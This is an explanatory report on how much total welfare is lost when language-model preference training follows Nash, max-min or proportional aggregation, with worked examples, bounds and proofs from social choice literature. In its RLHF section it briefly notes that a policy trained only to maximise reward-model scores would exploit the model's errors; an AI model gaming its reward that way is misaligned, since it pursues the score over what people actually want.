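# How much total welfare proportional, Nash and max-min alignment of language models costs

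## Total welfare, fairness and preference training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model's answers to match human judgments about which answers are better. Those judgments often conflict, as when one person wants a blunt answer and another wants caveats. Training for the greatest total satisfaction may produce a model that always favors the majority over the minority. Economists and operations researchers have developed several fairer rules for combining conflicting preferences, but these usually lower total satisfaction. Working out how far it falls when a language model follows one of these rules involves both machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

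### How comparisons train a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws its answer from that distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers on different occasions. The distribution is called the model's policy. A developer can divide the probability between responses that different people like.

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a large body of text, then to imitate example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers go further because qualities such as politeness or safety rarely have one correct text to copy, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore hire annotators to read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take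 from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback, an annotator compared two models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. The annotator preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source over the one that named Jacob Zuma.

The comparisons then train a reward model, a function that gives each response y to a prompt a score r(y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

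probability that an annotator prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of about 0.4 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only gaps between scores matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction.

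In the last step the developers change the policy so that it earns a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

expected reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only to maximise its scores would exploit its errors. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

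The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β·r(y)), then rescales the results to add up to one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes explicit that high-reward responses therefore gain probability only relative to where they began. For example, suppose β is 1 and two responses' scores differ by 0.405, the gap for a 60/40 split. The higher-scored response ends at 60% if the starting model gave each of them 50%, but at only 14% if it started at 10%.

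### How a single reward hides disagreement

This pipeline does not record who preferred what. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers a group in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and argues that training on the average will optimise for directness. The reward model learns a score gap of 0.405 in favour of directness, the same gap it would learn if every annotator chose directness six times out of ten. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes disagreement as shrinking the margin between two responses instead of showing up as uncertainty. At a 50/50 split the margin vanishes, and a population divided between two strongly held views looks the same as an indifferent one.

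Pooling assumes that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out. That is a fair assumption for a factual question such as who governs South Africa, but a poor one for how blunt a model should be, where there may be no true answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, which had 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about model behaviour are subjective and depend on context. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects also replace split votes with the majority's label before fitting the reward, so a 60 to 40 split is treated as unanimous.

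Two papers seem to contradict each other on how badly the minority fares after that. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups of almost equal size, each with its own favourite response. RLHF without the penalty gives all of the probability to the larger group's favourite, however thin the majority. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a seemingly opposite result for a model where utility is linear in a fixed set of features and training prompts match those seen in use. In that model, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on welfare as picking an annotator at random for each prompt and following that person's choice, so the minority keeps its share.

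Both results are right, because the two papers use the fitted reward differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the model choose between responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities, which corresponds to β = 1 and a starting model that gives both responses equal probability. Kim and colleagues let β grow without limit. With a 60/40 split and equal starting probabilities, the majority's response gets 60% at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. Most of the damage to the minority therefore comes from optimising the reward hard. The fitted reward doesn't show that a minority exists, but it still reflects the minority's preferences unless a majority vote overwrote the labels before fitting.

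### Utility and three rules for combining it

In this report, a user is anyone whose preferences count in training, whether or not they ever rated a response. To measure how much a policy helps or harms a user, we need a number for how good each response is for them, which we call the user's utility for that response. A user's utility under a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability that the policy gives each response. Total welfare is the sum of all users' utilities under the policy.

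*Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) studies the simplest version of the problem, in which a group divides a budget among projects. This is mathematically the same as dividing probability among responses. Each person either approves of an option or does not, and their utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to options they approve of. For a language model, that is the probability that they get an acceptable response.

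The utilitarian rule picks the policy with the highest total welfare. Its weakness is that it ignores how welfare is distributed. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out, a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 scores the same as one where everybody has 0.5.

The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the policy with the highest product of utilities, which favours even distributions. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the product for two people, one from each half, is 4 under the first response and 3 under the second. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so the rule weighs gains and losses in percentages. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*,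 state the principle for two people, which is that a transfer is justified if the gainer's utility rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. Under this test, someone whose utility is close to zero has a very strong claim to a transfer.

The max-min rule makes the lowest utility as high as possible, an idea that Bertsimas and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. When several policies tie, a common refinement maximizes the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. Michorzewski and colleagues note that copying a voter many times doesn't change the outcome under the max-min rule, whereas the copies add influence under the Nash rule.

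### Proportional representation and a misleading name

Proportional representation is based on influence rather than utility, and requires a group's influence on the policy to match its share of the population. Its purest form is random dictatorship, which gives each response a probability equal to the share of users who rank it first, so each user has the same chance of deciding the answer. Kim and colleagues treat this as perfect proportional alignment and define weaker versions, in which the probability of every group's favourite response is at least a stated fraction of the group's share. Their definition counts only first choices, so a response that everybody ranks second gets no credit.

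Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, a single trained model can reproduce the welfare effects of random dictatorship exactly or arbitrarily closely. The randomness of the model's responses replaces the random draw, so a developer does not need to run an actual lottery among users.

Two terms here are easy to misread. In operations research, "proportional fairness" means the Nash rule, and the proportions are percentage changes in utility, as in the transfer test above, not groups' shares of the population. Nash learning from human feedback, the "NLHF" in the title of Kim and colleagues' paper, is named after the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. It does not maximise the product of utilities, and in the near-tied example it gives the larger group everything, as RLHF without the penalty does.

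### Six users against four

Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the relative drop in total welfare:

price of fairness = (best total − fair total) / best total

The price of fairness is the share of the best possible total welfare that is lost under the fair solution. If utilities are never negative and the best total is above zero, the price lies between 0, when no welfare is lost, and 1, when all of it is lost.

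Suppose ten users send the same prompt. Six accept only response a, and four accept only response b. The case comes from Michorzewski and colleagues, who remark that a 60/40 division seems more appropriate here than ignoring the four. Let p be the probability of a. Each of the six has utility p and each of the four has 1 − p, so total welfare is 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. This increases with p, so the utilitarian rule chooses p = 1.

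The Nash rule maximises p⁶(1 − p)⁴, whose logarithm peaks where 6/p = 4/(1 − p), at p = 0.6. Random dictatorship also gives 60%, based on the share of first choices. The max-min rule maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5.

| Rule | Probability of a | Utility of each of the six | Utility of each of the four | Total welfare | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
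| Nash | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 13.3% |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 13.3% |
| Max-min | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 16.7% |

Under the Nash rule, the six users together lose 2.4 units of utility and the four gain 1.6, so the net loss in total welfare is 0.8 units.

### What moves the figure

The example shows that no single percentage, such as 13%, can describe how much fairness in a language model reduces total welfare, because small changes to the example change the percentage a lot.

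With nine users against one, the Nash rule and random dictatorship lose 8.9% of the highest possible total welfare, less than before, because the minority is smaller. The max-min rule still splits the probability evenly and now loses 44.4%.

Adding a response can change the results even more. In the six-against-four example, if there is also a compromise response c, nobody's favourite but worth 0.8 to everyone, the best total becomes 8, from always giving c. The Nash and max-min rules do this, so their loss falls to zero. Random dictatorship still divides the probability 60/40 between a and b, for a total of 5.2 and a loss of 35%. The Nash rule and proportional representation, which looked identical in the table, can therefore produce very different totals.

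The percentage of welfare lost also depends on how utility is measured. Wojtowicz and colleagues count a user's welfare as the gain over choosing between the two responses at random. On that scale, the utilitarian total in the original example is 1 instead of 6, and random dictatorship achieves 0.2, a loss of 80%, although every user receives the same answers as before. Strength of preference also matters, because if b were worth twice as much to each of the four as a is to each of the six, the utilitarian rule would switch to b. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that comparisons do not record that strength.

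How much total welfare a fair rule loses depends on the rule, how users disagree, what responses the model can give and how utility is measured. Bertsimas and colleagues derive limits on this loss from little more than the number of people involved, but ordinary losses may be far below the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. That pattern did not arise in the four datasets of real human choices they examined, one of which covered language-model responses, and the loss was limited.

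## The largest possible loss for a given number of people

The ten users who split six to four lost 13.3% of the best possible total under the Nash rule and 16.7% under the max-min rule. Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how large such losses can get for a given number of people, n, by looking for the preferences and options that make a fair rule lose the most. They were motivated by air traffic control, where bad weather forces a regulator to divide delays among airlines, but their result applies to many decisions that give each of n people some amount of utility.

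### The two bounds

The bounds assume that nobody's utility is ever negative and that everybody has the same highest achievable utility, which is 1 after scaling. They also assume that the set of achievable outcomes is convex and compact, where an outcome is the full list of everyone's utilities. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. "Compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its edge, which guarantees that a best outcome exists.

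Under these conditions:

Nash rule: price of fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

Max-min rule: price of fairness ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Users | Largest loss, Nash rule | Largest loss, max-min rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99.9996% |

The max-min rule is far worse than the Nash rule in the last row, though the two look almost equally bad there. In the worst case for a million users, the Nash rule keeps about 1/500 of the best total, and the max-min rule keeps about 1/250,000. For large n, the share kept is roughly 2/√n under the Nash rule and 4/n under the max-min rule.

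### Populations that reach the bounds

Suppose 100 users send the same prompt, and there are 91 possible responses. Ten users want the same response, and the other 90 each want one that nobody else wants. A user gets utility 1 from the response they want and 0 from any other, so each user's expected utility is the probability that the model gives the response they want.

The utilitarian rule always gives the shared response, for a total of 10. When users fall into separate camps like this, the Nash rule gives each camp's response a probability equal to the camp's share of users, as it did in the 60/40 case. The shared response gets 10% and each of the others gets 1%. The ten users have a utility of 0.1 each and the other 90 have 0.01 each, so the total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The loss from 10 to 1.9 is 81%, which equals the bound.

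The loss in this example is largest when the group has ten users. If five users shared a response, the best total would be 5 and the Nash total 1.2, a loss of 76%. If 50 shared one, the best total would be 50, but the Nash rule would give their response half the probability, for a total of 25.5 and a loss of 49%. In general, the worst group size is √n, because the utilitarian rule gains a lot by serving a group that large, while the Nash rule still gives its response little probability.

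The max-min rule does worst when about half the users agree. If 50 users want the same response and the other 50 each want a different one, the rule gives all 51 responses the same probability. Each user then has a utility of 1/51, so the total is 1.96 instead of the maximum of 50, a loss of 96.1%. The Nash rule loses 49% on the same population.

Bertsimas and colleagues built their worst cases from a communications network. Some connections use one link each and can all run at once, while each of the others uses every link, so nothing else can run at the same time. The single-link connections correspond to users who share a response, and the others to users who each want their own.

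In the 100-user example, any policy that gives each of the 90 isolated users at least a 1% chance of their response must put at least 90% of the probability on those responses, so its total cannot exceed 1.9, whether or not it was chosen by multiplying utilities. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, found the same pattern in cake-cutting, where n people divide a good and each must receive a piece worth at least 1/n of the whole by their own valuation. The best total can exceed the best fair total by a factor that grows like √n. In their worst-case construction with 100 people, the best fair total is also 19% of the best total. They call their requirement "proportionality", a third meaning of the word besides the two introduced earlier.

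### Why the Nash rule cannot lose more

The proof starts from a small change of policy. Let Nᵢ be user i's utility under the Nash policy and uᵢ the same user's utility under some other policy. Convexity lets the developer mix a little of the other policy into the Nash policy. The mixture cannot have a higher product of utilities, because the Nash policy already has the highest. The logarithm of the product changes at a rate equal to the sum of everyone's proportional changes in utility, so that sum cannot be positive:

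(u₁ − N₁)/N₁ + … + (uₙ − Nₙ)/Nₙ ≤ 0

This is the first-order condition. It is the same as

u₁/N₁ + … + uₙ/Nₙ ≤ n

The Nash rule therefore gives everyone a utility of at least 1/n. Some policy gives user i a utility of 1 and nobody else a utility below zero, so 1/Nᵢ is at most n.

Dividing the inequality by n gives

w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ 1, where wᵢ = 1/(nNᵢ)

The outcomes that satisfy this with equality form a straight line for two users and a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in more dimensions, for more users. The Nash outcome lies on this hyperplane and no achievable outcome lies beyond it, which makes it a supporting hyperplane. The weights wᵢ lie between 1/n and 1, and users who do well under the Nash rule have low weights.

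The next step keeps only this inequality and the fact that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Dropping the other restrictions on the achievable set cannot lower the best total, so the new maximum is an upper limit on the original one. Finding it is a knapsack problem in which the bag holds a total weight of 1, each user is an item of value 1 and weight wᵢ, and items can be cut into fractions. Packing the lightest items first gives the most value. If x users fit, counting a fraction for the last one, the best achievable total is at most x.

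It remains to show that the Nash total cannot be too small when x users fit. User i's Nash utility is 1/(nwᵢ), and the weights of the packed users add up to 1. Their combined Nash utility is smallest when they all have the same weight, 1/x. Each then has a utility of x/n, and together they have x²/n. The remaining n − x users have at least 1/n each. The Nash total is therefore at least (x² + n − x)/n, and dividing by the limit of x on the best total gives

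share kept ≥ x/n + 1/x − 1/n

The right-hand side is lowest at x = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n. For 100 users, this minimum is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01, or 19%.

The max-min bound comes from a similar argument. Let φ be the highest utility that a policy can guarantee to everyone at once. The supporting hyperplane passes through the outcome in which everyone has exactly φ. Its weights add up to 1, no single weight exceeds φ, and the bag holds a total weight of φ. The users left out of the bag have a combined weight of 1 − φ, so there are at least (1 − φ)/φ of them, and at most n + 1 − 1/φ users fit inside. The max-min total is at least nφ, so its share of the largest possible total is at least nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ). This bound is lowest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

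### The exact figure for two people

The max-min bound is exact for every n, but the example used to prove the Nash bound reaches it exactly only when √n is a whole number, because otherwise no group can have exactly the worst size. The difference is usually tiny. With ten users, a group of three produces a loss of 46.7%, and the formula gives 46.8%.

For two people the gap is larger. The formula gives 8.6%, whereas the true maximum is 6.7%. To see why, call the two Nash utilities A and B, with A the larger. Both are at least 1/2. The supporting line is u₁/(2A) + u₂/(2B) = 1, so if the first user gets 1, the second can get at most 2B − B/A. The share kept is therefore at least

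(A + B) / (1 + 2B − B/A)

This is lowest when B = 1/2 and A = (1 + √3)/4, or about 0.683, and its value there is 93.3%.

Two responses are enough to produce this loss. Response a is worth 1 to the first user and 0.268 to the second. Response b is worth nothing to the first user and 1 to the second. The utilitarian rule always gives a, for a total of 1.268. The Nash rule gives a 68.3% of the time, which leaves the users with 0.683 and 0.5 on average, a total of 1.183. Caragiannis and colleagues found the same limit for two people sharing a cake. They state it as the ratio of the best total to the best fair total, which is 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072. Under the max-min rule, two people can lose up to 11.1% of the best total.

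### Randomising between responses

A language model fits the convexity assumption well because its policy is a probability distribution. If one policy gives a user a utility of 0.2 and another gives 0.8, a developer can blend the two equally to give that user 0.5. Every other user also gets the average of their utilities under the two policies.

This stops working if the model always gives its single most likely response. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a decision-maker can give everything to one of two people, who then has a utility of 1 while the other has 0, or split the resources, which leaves both with a small utility ε. Similarly, a prompt to a language model might have two responses that are each worth 1 to one user and 0 to the other, and a bland third response worth 0.05 to both. Without randomising, the Nash and max-min rules both choose the bland response, and the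 total falls from 1 to 0.1, a 90% loss with only two users. If the model can randomise, both rules give each of the two good responses half the time, and no welfare is lost.

Averaging utilities over random responses assumes that people value a gamble between two answers at the average of the answers' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training from annotators who disagree, defends adding up users' utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but notes that the theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, while its own utilities describe fixed outcomes. An annotator who compares two finished answers does not reveal whether an even chance of either would be worth the midpoint. The average is a reasonable summary for someone who asks hundreds of everyday questions. It is harder to defend for someone who asks one question about a medical emergency, where an even chance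 of a useful or a useless answer may be worth much less than half as much as a useful answer.

Developers also usually keep the trained policy near the starting model. A fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them leaves the set of policies convex, so the part of the proof that relies on convexity still holds. But the limit may prevent the model from giving a rare response with a probability close to 1, in which case the users who want that response have a lower maximum utility than everyone else.

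### Choosing a zero

The bounds also require non-negative utilities, and the Nash rule needs a meaningful zero point. The rule fails with negative utilities because two utilities of −3 have a higher product (9) than two utilities of 2 (4). *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in strategic dilemmas, has payoffs from −10 to 10, so its Nash measure subtracts each player's lowest payoff in the game before multiplying. *TriAlign* (2026), a method for training a model to serve several social groups, adds a small positive constant to each group's reward before taking the product, for numerical stability.

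Either adjustment can change which policy wins, because it moves the zero point of the utility scale. In the six-against-four example, adding 1 to everyone's utility under every response leaves each user's preferences unchanged but raises the Nash probability of the majority's response from 60% to 80%. Adding 2 raises it to 100%. This happens because the Nash rule depends on percentage changes in utility, and the added utility makes the minority's losses smaller in percentage terms. A constant that is small relative to the rewards has little effect, but one of similar size can remove much of the rule's protection for minorities.

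Comparison data determine only the gaps between scores, so the zero has to come from elsewhere. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes Nash welfare as comparing each person's relative improvement over a benchmark. For a language model, the benchmark could be a refusal to answer or the starting model's usual response. If it is the starting model, some policies will leave some users worse off and give them negative utilities. The bounds then apply only if the developer rules those policies out.

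The max-min rule is less sensitive to adding the same amount to everyone's utility. The worst-off person and the chosen policy stay the same, but the percentage loss shrinks because the same absolute loss is divided by a larger total.

### Users with more at stake

Scaling everyone's maximum utility to 1 treats each person's favourite response as equally valuable. This makes comparisons between people simple, but it hides cases where an answer matters far more to some people than to others.

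Suppose response a is worth 10 to one user, response b is worth 1 to another, and neither gets anything from the other's response. Always giving a produces the highest total, 10. The Nash rule gives each response half the time, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten does not change which policy has the highest product of utilities. The total is then 5.5 and the loss is 45%, far above the 6.7% limit for two people with the same maximum utility.

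Under the max-min rule, the loss depends on whether the developer rescales utilities before looking for the lowest one. Bertsimas and colleagues rescale them by comparing the fraction of their own maximum that each person gets. Their version also splits the probability equally and loses 45%. If the developer compares raw utilities instead, response a gets a probability of only 1/11, both users end up with 0.91, and the loss is 82%. This loss approaches 100% as the first user's stake grows, so the number of people alone no longer limits it.

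For unequal maxima, Bertsimas and colleagues give

Nash share kept ≥ (2√n − 1)/n × (lowest maximum / highest maximum) + 1/n − (lowest maximum / sum of maxima)

Max-min share kept ≥ 4n/(n + 1)² × (average maximum / highest maximum)

In the two-user example, these formulas allow losses of up to 50% and 51%, slightly above the actual 45%. The gap can be wider when one person's stake is much larger than everyone else's. With 100 users, the max-min formula then allows a loss of up to 99.96%.

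A better limit on the loss in such extreme cases is 1 − 1/n, or 99% for 100 users, and it holds whatever the stakes. The Nash rule and the rescaled max-min rule both guarantee every user at least 1/n of their own maximum, so the total under either rule is at least 1/n of the sum of all the maxima. The best total cannot be larger than that sum. The loss gets arbitrarily close to the limit when every user wants a different response and one of them has an enormous stake. When all users have the same maximum, the Nash limit for 100 users is 81%.

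### Between total welfare and the worst-off

A developer does not have to choose between ignoring inequality and caring only about the lowest utility. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study a family of rules with a single setting, α, which measures aversion to inequality. The rule with setting α picks the policy that maximises

u₁^(1−α)/(1 − α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1 − α)

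and at α = 1, where this formula breaks down, it maximises the sum of logarithms.

The setting α controls how much extra weight a worse-off person receives. A small gain for someone with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If one user has half the utility of another, an equal small gain for the first counts the same when α = 0, twice as much when α = 1 and four times as much when α = 2. The utilitarian rule is the case α = 0, and the Nash rule is the case α = 1. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the max-min outcome.

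For n people with equal maximum utilities, the worst-case share kept is at least the lowest value, for x between 1 and n, of

(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x)

At α = 1 this simplifies to x/n + 1/x − 1/n, the same expression as in the Nash proof. As α grows, the general formula's lowest value approaches the max-min figure, 4n/(n + 1)². Bertsimas and colleagues constructed populations to test how close the formula comes to real worst cases. Across the values they tried, the losses in these populations were on average half a percentage point, and at most 2.3 points, below those given by the formula.

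They summarise the worst-case loss as 1 − Θ(n^(−α/(α+1))). The Θ means that the share of total welfare kept shrinks at that rate, up to a constant factor.

| Rule | Largest loss, 4 users | Largest loss, 100 users | Largest loss, 1,000,000 users | Share kept shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (utilitarian) | 0% | 0% | 0% | no change |
| α = 0.5 | 18.3% | 64.3% | 98.1% | 1/n^(1/3) |
| α = 1 (Nash) | 25% | 81% | 99.8% | 1/n^(1/2) |
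| α = 2 | 29.9% | 90.0% | 99.98% | 1/n^(2/3) |
| Max-min | 36% | 96.1% | 99.9996% | 1/n |

A small α reduces the loss less than one might expect. At α = 0.5, a million users can still lose 98.1% of total welfare, because any fixed aversion to inequality eventually causes large losses when enough people each want something different.

Papers on RLHF also use "alpha aggregation" for a separate family of rules. In the version that *APPA* (2026) builds on, α runs from minus infinity, which selects the lowest reward, to plus infinity, which selects the highest. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these rules' choices, so they don't require choosing a zero. The bounds in the table do not apply to them.

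### Why a million users need not lose 99.8%

These bounds don't rule out fair training for a model with many millions of users, because we can infer very little about the loss from the number of users alone. If 600,000 users accept only response a and 400,000 accept only response b, the Nash rule loses 13.3%, the same as when six users accept only a and four accept only b. The Nash bound, however, rises from 46.8% for ten users to 99.8% for a million.

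The loss reaches the higher figure only in a very unusual population, where a thousand users share one acceptable response and each of the other 999,000 needs a different one that nobody else can use. Real users ask for many different things, but their wishes overlap. A limit based on the number of possible responses can be much lower than one based on the number of users.

In that population, even the utilitarian rule achieves an average utility of only 0.001, because it pleases 1,000 people and leaves 999,000 with nothing. The inequality in the Nash proof still holds if x stands for the best total itself, so the share of the best total that the Nash rule keeps is always at least that total divided by n. This lower bound is the highest average utility any policy can achieve, with each user's favourite response worth 1. The Nash rule can therefore lose nearly everything only when every policy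 gives users a low average utility. If some policy can bring the average user to 0.8, the Nash rule loses at most 20%, whether there are a hundred users or a hundred million.

The max-min rule has no such safeguard. Suppose 800,000 users share a preferred response and 200,000 each want their own. The Nash rule gives the shared response 80% of the time and loses 20% of the possible total welfare. The max-min rule gives each of the 200,001 responses the same tiny probability, so total welfare falls from 800,000 to about 5. A developer with a large user base therefore risks losing much more welfare by applying the max-min rule to individuals than by applying the Nash rule.

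Bertsimas and colleagues measured losses in the air traffic problem that prompted this research, using records of about 4,000 flights by four airlines on each of two days of bad weather. They defined an airline's utility as the delay it would save compared with the regulator's existing schedule. On one of the days, the plan with the greatest total saving gave one airline no saving. When they counted the delay of each flight, the Nash rule lost 5% to 7% of the greatest total saving, while the largest possible loss for four parties is 25%. The max-min rule lost 6% to 8.5%, while its largest possible loss is 36%.

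The losses were larger when Bertsimas and colleagues counted passengers' delays on the same days. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so the possible savings were no longer equal. The Nash rule then lost 21% to 23%, against a limit of 37% from the formula for unequal maxima. The max-min rule lost 27% to 31%, against a limit of 53%. They concluded that losses fairly close to the worst case can occur in practice. Their data had only four parties, though, and with so few the bounds are still low enough to be informative.

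## The loss when probability is shared among possible responses

For a model with a million users, a limit on the loss based on the number of users is too close to 100% to be useful. Michorzewski and colleagues instead derive a limit from the number of options. By their argument, if there are ten possible responses to a prompt, the Nash rule loses at most 52% of the highest possible total welfare, whether a hundred people or a million send it.

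### Approving some responses and not others

Each of n users approves at least one of m responses, and a user's utility is again the probability of getting an approved one. Total utility is highest when the model always gives the response with the most supporters, and it then equals the number of those supporters. Each user's maximum utility is 1, so the equal maxima that Bertsimas and colleagues had to assume follow from the setup.

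m can be small even though a language model can write a very large number of different texts. Two texts count as one kind of response if exactly the same users approve of them, because shifting probability from one to the other changes nobody's utility.

Models also write a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of drawing it from a list. Blair and Larson (2025) prove in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this does not restrict the choice of policy. To match a chosen distribution over complete texts exactly, the model picks each next token with probability proportional to the total probability of the texts that begin with what it has written so far plus that token. This method requires listing every candidate text, so it is practical only when there are few of them.

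Approvals don't capture how much a user likes a response. In the six-against-four example, the compromise response c was worth 0.8 to everyone, but it counts as perfect if all ten users approve it and as worthless if they approve only their favourites. Approvals also don't capture a taste for variety, because a user is assumed to gain as much when the probability of an acceptable response rises from 0% to 10% as when it rises from 90% to 100%.

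### What counts as a fair share

The fairness requirements in this literature start from the idea that each of n users controls 1/n of the probability.

Individual fair share requires each of n users to have a utility of at least 1/n. With 100 users, each must get an acceptable response at least 1% of the time.

Group fair share requires that, for any group S of the n users, the responses that at least one member approves have a combined probability of at least |S|/n, where |S| is the group's size. When six users approve only a and four approve only b, individual fair share guarantees b a probability of 10%, but group fair share guarantees it 40%.

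Group fair share still allows very wasteful policies. Suppose 100 users approve one shared response, and each also approves a private response that nobody else likes. (This simplifies a population in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* by Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020.) A policy that gives each private response with 1% probability satisfies group fair share, but each user gets a response they approve only 1% of the time. If the policy always gave the shared response, every user would approve every time.

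Average fair share requires that if all members of a group S of the n users approve some response in common, their average utility is at least |S|/n. When all 100 users approve the same response, S includes everyone, so their average utility must be 1 and the model must always give that response.

The core is a concept from game theory. A policy is in the core if no group S could make every member better off than under the policy by taking its |S|/n share of the probability and assigning it to any responses it liked. This comparison assumes that the group gets no benefit from the rest of the probability.

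A six-user example in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) shows how these requirements differ. Three users approve a, and each of them also approves one of b₁, b₂ and b₃. Of the other three, one approves only b₁, one only b₂ and one only b₃. The max-min rule gives each b a third of the probability, so everyone has a utility of 1/3. This satisfies group fair share. But the three users who approve a are half the population, and if they put their half of the probability on a, each would have a utility of 1/2. The max-min policy therefore fails average fair share and the core.

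The Nash rule gives all four responses 25%, which satisfies both. The three users who approve response a now have a welfare of 1/2 each, the other three have 1/4 each, and total welfare rises from 2 to 2.25, out of a possible 3. Protecting a group that agrees on a response can raise total welfare, because that response satisfies several people at once.

A four-user example in *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows that average fair share and the core are separate requirements. One user approves a, one approves a and b, one approves b, and one approves c. A policy that gives a and b 35% each and c 30% meets average fair share. It is not in the core, because the first three users could split their 75% of the probability equally between a and b, raising each from 35% to 37.5%.

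### A cap that applies to every fair rule

In the previous section's worst case for 100 users, guaranteeing everyone a 1% chance of their response was enough to lose 81% of the best total. That guarantee is individual fair share, and a similar population gives a cap in terms of m. For a whole number k, suppose k users approve only response a, and k² others each approve only a response that nobody else approves. The best total for these k² + k users is k, from always giving a.

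Individual fair share requires each private response to have a probability of at least 1/(k² + k). Together the private responses need at least k/(k + 1), which leaves at most 1/(k + 1) for a. The k users who want a therefore have a combined utility of at most k/(k + 1). If a gets all that it can, the others also have k/(k + 1) between them, and moving more probability to private responses only lowers the total. So the total cannot exceed 2k/(k + 1), and

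share kept ≤ 2/(k + 1)

Adding responses that nobody approves doesn't change any of this, so the example works for any m from k² + 1 up to (k + 1)². For these values, √m is at most k + 1, so the share kept is at most 2/√m.

With k = 9, nine users want response a and 81 each want a private response. Adding 18 unwanted responses brings the number of responses, m, to 100. No policy that satisfies individual fair share can then achieve more than 20% of the best total welfare. Every user in this example accepts exactly one response, and Michorzewski and colleagues suggest that fairness and total welfare conflict most when people are this inflexible.

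### Why group guarantees barely worsen the worst case

Michorzewski and colleagues found that stronger fairness requirements barely lower the cap further, even though they rule out more policies. Average fair share prevents a policy from neglecting a large group that agrees on something, which guarantees a minimum level of total welfare.

The Nash rule satisfies average fair share because of the inequality behind its bound in the previous section, where Nᵢ is user i's utility under the Nash policy and uᵢ is their utility under any other:

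u₁/N₁ + … + uₙ/Nₙ ≤ n

Suppose everyone in a group S approves of response x and the other policy always gives x. Each member then has uᵢ = 1, so the sum of 1/Nᵢ over the group is at most n, and the average of 1/Nᵢ is at most n/|S|. The average of positive numbers is never less than one divided by the average of their reciprocals, so the group's average utility Nᵢ is at least |S|/n.

The same inequality shows that the Nash policy is in the core. If a group S could use |S|/n of the probability to make all its members better off, then some policy would give each of them more than n/|S| times their Nash utility. Their terms alone would then add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality.

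*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) proves that the result about the core holds for graded utilities, not just approvals. Blair and Larson apply it to text, measuring how much a person likes a statement by the probability that a model of that person's views would write it. In a small test with 81 possible four-token texts, groups of simulated people could do better by breaking away from the utilitarian policy or a uniform one, but not from the Nash policy.

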